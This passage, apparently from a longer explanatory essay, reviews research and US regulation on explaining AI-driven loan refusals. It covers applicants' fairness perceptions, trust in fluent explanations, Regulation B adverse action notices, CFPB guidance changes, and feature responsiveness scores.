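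In an online experiment, Binns and colleagues divided 325 people into five groups. Each group saw one of four kinds of explanation or none, and the kind of explanation made little difference to the ratings. It made more difference when another 65 people saw the same refusal explained in all four ways. They rated the comparison with a past customer worst, especially relative to the explanation of what change would have altered the result. An applicant normally gets one letter, so the larger experiment is closer to her situation unless she applies to several lenders.

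*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of an explanation from the effects of other safeguards. The 267 participants read a story in which a bank refused Kim a loan. The story had 24 versions, which varied by whether they included an explanation, a human check or a chance to appeal, and by whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. The explanation gave the weight of each fact in the decision and the changes that would have got Kim the loan.

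People who saw the explanation rated the information as much fairer. The explanation accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings that the other factors left unexplained. A chance to appeal made the process seem fairer, and accounted for 14% by the same measure. The human check had no detectable effect, and the data were about seven times as likely if the check had no effect as if it had one. But in this story an employee looked only at cases where the system's confidence was low, so the result may not apply to a loan officer who decides every case.

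Ratings of the process predicted overall fairness about three times as strongly as ratings of the information, so a good letter may not make a decision seem much fairer if there is no way to appeal. Even with an appeal, people felt that Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating for having a voice rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the kind of appeal.

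Participants in these experiments didn't have to find a mistake or write an appeal, and none had been refused a loan of their own. The researchers also made up the explanations rather than taking them from a scoring model. An explanation can therefore raise such ratings without being true, and a lender could get high ratings with a plausible letter that misstates how its model reached the decision.

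### From reading to contesting

In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight mentioned the facts the system used or their weights, and ten mentioned the use of AI itself. Asked which of five formats would best support a challenge, they gave the most votes (29%) to a combination of weights and counterfactuals. The specimen letter with the 80 points also combines the two. In the main study, however, 23 of the 134 people who saw an explanation said that adding information could make it harder to understand.

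The experts in *The explanation dialogues* had a similar worry about LORE, a method that explains a decision with rules. They couldn't tell how changes other than the one LORE suggested would affect the result. One called the explanation "too difficult for a random bank consumer", though this was a guess that wasn't tested on consumers. The experts suggested adding ordinary text.

An applicant may also benefit from knowing which changes would not have helped. A semi-factual explanation tells her, for example, that the lender would have refused her even if she had asked for €1,000 less. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) showed people 32 invented loan applications and asked which of two pieces of feedback from the bank was more useful. According to its subtitle, people prefer the more elaborate kind.

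People who choose the more useful feedback may still not use it. Researchers could test this more directly by planting a fault in the file, such as an income of €1,200 instead of €2,100, and sending some participants a vague letter and others a detailed one. They could then count how many in each group noticed the fault and how many wrote an objection that would succeed. They could run the same test with a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin.

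### Trust in a fluent explanation

Explanations make people trust a system more. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), each participant worked through 15 loan scenarios with each AI system and then rated it. Average trust was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a basic one, 3.87 with one that added context, and 4.22 when participants could ask questions. Explanations influenced novices the most.

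Text written by an LLM has a similar effect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added such text to charts that explained an AI system's output. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.351 and their trust by 0.255. Because people rated their own understanding, those ratings would also rise if the text were clear but wrong.

More trust can harm a refused applicant. If the lender has misread her payslip, a friendly chatbot that answers all her questions may persuade her to accept the refusal. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) concentrates on people like her, who can follow an explanation but don't know enough to check the answer. One of its formats gives them two explanations to encourage a more critical view. A lender is unlikely to argue against its own refusal in the letter, but a consumer adviser could ask another LLM to do so.

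### Loan officers who see an explanation

A loan officer has to notice when the AI recommendation is wrong, and an explanation might help by showing that the system relied on a misread payslip. The evidence on whether explanations improve such decisions is inconclusive. Binns and colleagues cite earlier research in which users, mainly experts, relied too much on some systems and distrusted others despite reassurances about their accuracy. Explanations often increased reliance, but could reduce it when people thought they contained too little information. A general rise or fall in reliance doesn't help, because the officer needs to rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

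A lender could test this on its own staff by combining two study designs. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants judged an applicant's creditworthiness alone, then again with advice from an AI system, and each time named the three facts that mattered most to them. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared people who saw no AI prediction, only a prediction, or a prediction with one of four types of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals. The lender would use past loans with known outcomes and count how often loan officers change their minds. The results below are invented.

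| Files | Officers who switch to the AI's answer without an explanation | Officers who switch with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The officer was wrong and the AI right | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| The officer was right and the AI wrong | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

In this example, the explanation makes officers defer more often whether or not the AI is right. A lender that looked only at the first row would conclude that the explanation had improved the officers' judgment. The lender should also test officers under their usual workload, since someone with ten minutes per file may check less than a volunteer in an experiment.

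### Fifty years of reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender must, within 30 days, send a notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant she can request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* adds that she has 60 days to ask.

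Under Regulation B, a lender can't just tell a rejected applicant that she "failed to achieve a qualifying score". It must describe the factors it actually considered and include every principal reason, according to official comments on the rule quoted in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023). But it doesn't have to explain how a factor affected the result. It can give "length of employment" as a reason, for example, without telling the applicant whether she needs one year in the job or five.

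Congress wanted the notices to educate people. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes the legislative history, which says a refused applicant would benefit from knowing, for example, that the reason was a recent change of job. The American rule also covers lenders that use no AI, and applicants don't have to show a threat to their fundamental rights. But the typical notice is much shorter than the explanation the CJEU expects under the GDPR.

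After half a century, it still isn't clear how to identify the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an applicant's debts and her missed payment would each have led to a refusal on their own, but the notice names only the debts. One kind of test keeps only the named reason. The model still refuses her, so the notice passes. Another kind removes only the named reason. The model still refuses her because of the missed payment, so the notice fails. The ban on leaving out a principal reason is a good argument for the second test. Shanklin and colleagues also examined an American bank's proposed procedure for choosing reasons with a variant of SHAP. They found that the purpose of the notices justified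 some of the choices in the procedure but didn't settle others.

### Guidance withdrawn, duty unchanged

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) twice applied these rules to AI. The CFPB (2022) confirmed that a lender must give specific reasons even if it relies on complex algorithms. The CFPB (2023) added that a lender may not tick a reason on the official sample form unless it was the actual reason.

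The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Regulation B still requires lenders to give the actual reasons, but they can no longer rely on the circulars for the regulator's view on AI.

Another change, the removal of the "effects test" from Regulation B, may matter more. Under that test, a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the regulation has not included the test since 21 July 2026. None of the three main changes Cooley lists concerns the notices. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) objects that the test had been in the regulation since 1977 and reflected what Congress intended.

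As a result, even an accurate notice may now be less useful to an applicant. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. An applicant may learn from her notice that her rental history counted against her and suspect that this criterion disadvantages people of her ethnic origin. She can no longer rely on the effects test in Regulation B and would have to argue that the Act itself still prohibits the practice.

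In Colorado, by contrast, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and let them correct mistakes from 1 January 2027, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state has since added loan servicing and debt collection to its definition of financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

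### Reasons that do not lead to a loan

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* notes that some analysts consider American notices rarely actionable. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured one form of the problem by simulating notices on three public credit datasets. For each refused person, they listed the four facts with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, then checked whether changing any one of them could get the person approved. These are the results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants.

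| | FICO data | German data | Give Me Credit data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change could be enough | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Only several changes together could be enough | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| No possible change is enough | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP names no fact that could be enough | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| LIME names no fact that could be enough | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

Leaving out facts that nobody can change, such as age, helped only a little on the FICO data, where 70.3% of the SHAP lists still contained nothing useful. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking each fact by its responsiveness instead:

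μ = (possible new values that lead to approval) / (all possible new values).

In their example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor could reduce the number of loans to two, one or zero. The model would approve the applicant at two of these three values, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval and scores 1. Age scores 0.

An explanation can name a fact that affects the decision and still mislead someone who doesn't know how much to change it, or in which direction. A model made of decision trees rejected one person who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. It would have approved another person, whose monthly income was $4,100, only if they earned at least $581 less. Earning less to get a loan is bad advice, but the result is strong evidence that something is wrong with the model.

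These figures understate how useful the notices are, because people also need reasons so they can correct mistakes and recognise discrimination. For the same reason, a European lender shouldn't follow the suggestion to withhold explanations from applicants who could not get approved by changing their circumstances. These applicants can still contest the refusal, and the letter could save them time by telling them that no change on their part would help.

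### Who has to do the work

Edwards and Veale, early sceptics of a right to an explanation, warned that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights. A refused applicant has to ask for the explanation, understand it, notice what is wrong and complain, perhaps while she is short of money. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 100 of them ask why. If 50 of those recognise the fault and ten complain, the other 990 refusals go unchallenged.

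This is a serious objection to relying on explanations alone. But ten complaints about the same postcode may be enough for a supervisor to investigate, and the other 990 people would benefit from the result. A single case can also help others. OQ's dispute with SCHUFA and CK's dispute over her phone contract changed what every credit agency in the EU has to disclose, though both took years of litigation, which few people would take on.

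Complaints help other people only if somebody collects and examines them. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The bureau blamed credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. A supervisor therefore can't use the number of complaints to measure how many people a lender has harmed. The bureau will stop publishing what people write in their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*, and consumer advocates warn that this will make patterns of misconduct harder to see.

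If a consumer organisation collected 300 refusal letters from one lender and all of them cited "irregular income", it might discover that the lender's LLM misreads shift workers' payslips. It could not calculate how often this happens, because the letters would come only from people who had asked for an explanation and shared it. An auditor with access to all the lender's applications could calculate the error rate, and could use the letters to decide what to test first.

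The duty to give reasons can also protect people who never read them. A lender that must be able to name the reasons for any refusal has to consider this when it chooses a model. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, the American requirements have strongly shaped how lenders use algorithms.

Some objections concern the whole system rather than one refusal. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, argues that people also need to know why an organisation built and introduced the system. An applicant might accept that the lender applied its model correctly to her and still object to its use of an LLM to judge covering letters. A consumer organisation can raise that objection for everyone, without waiting for an applicant whose letter decided her case.
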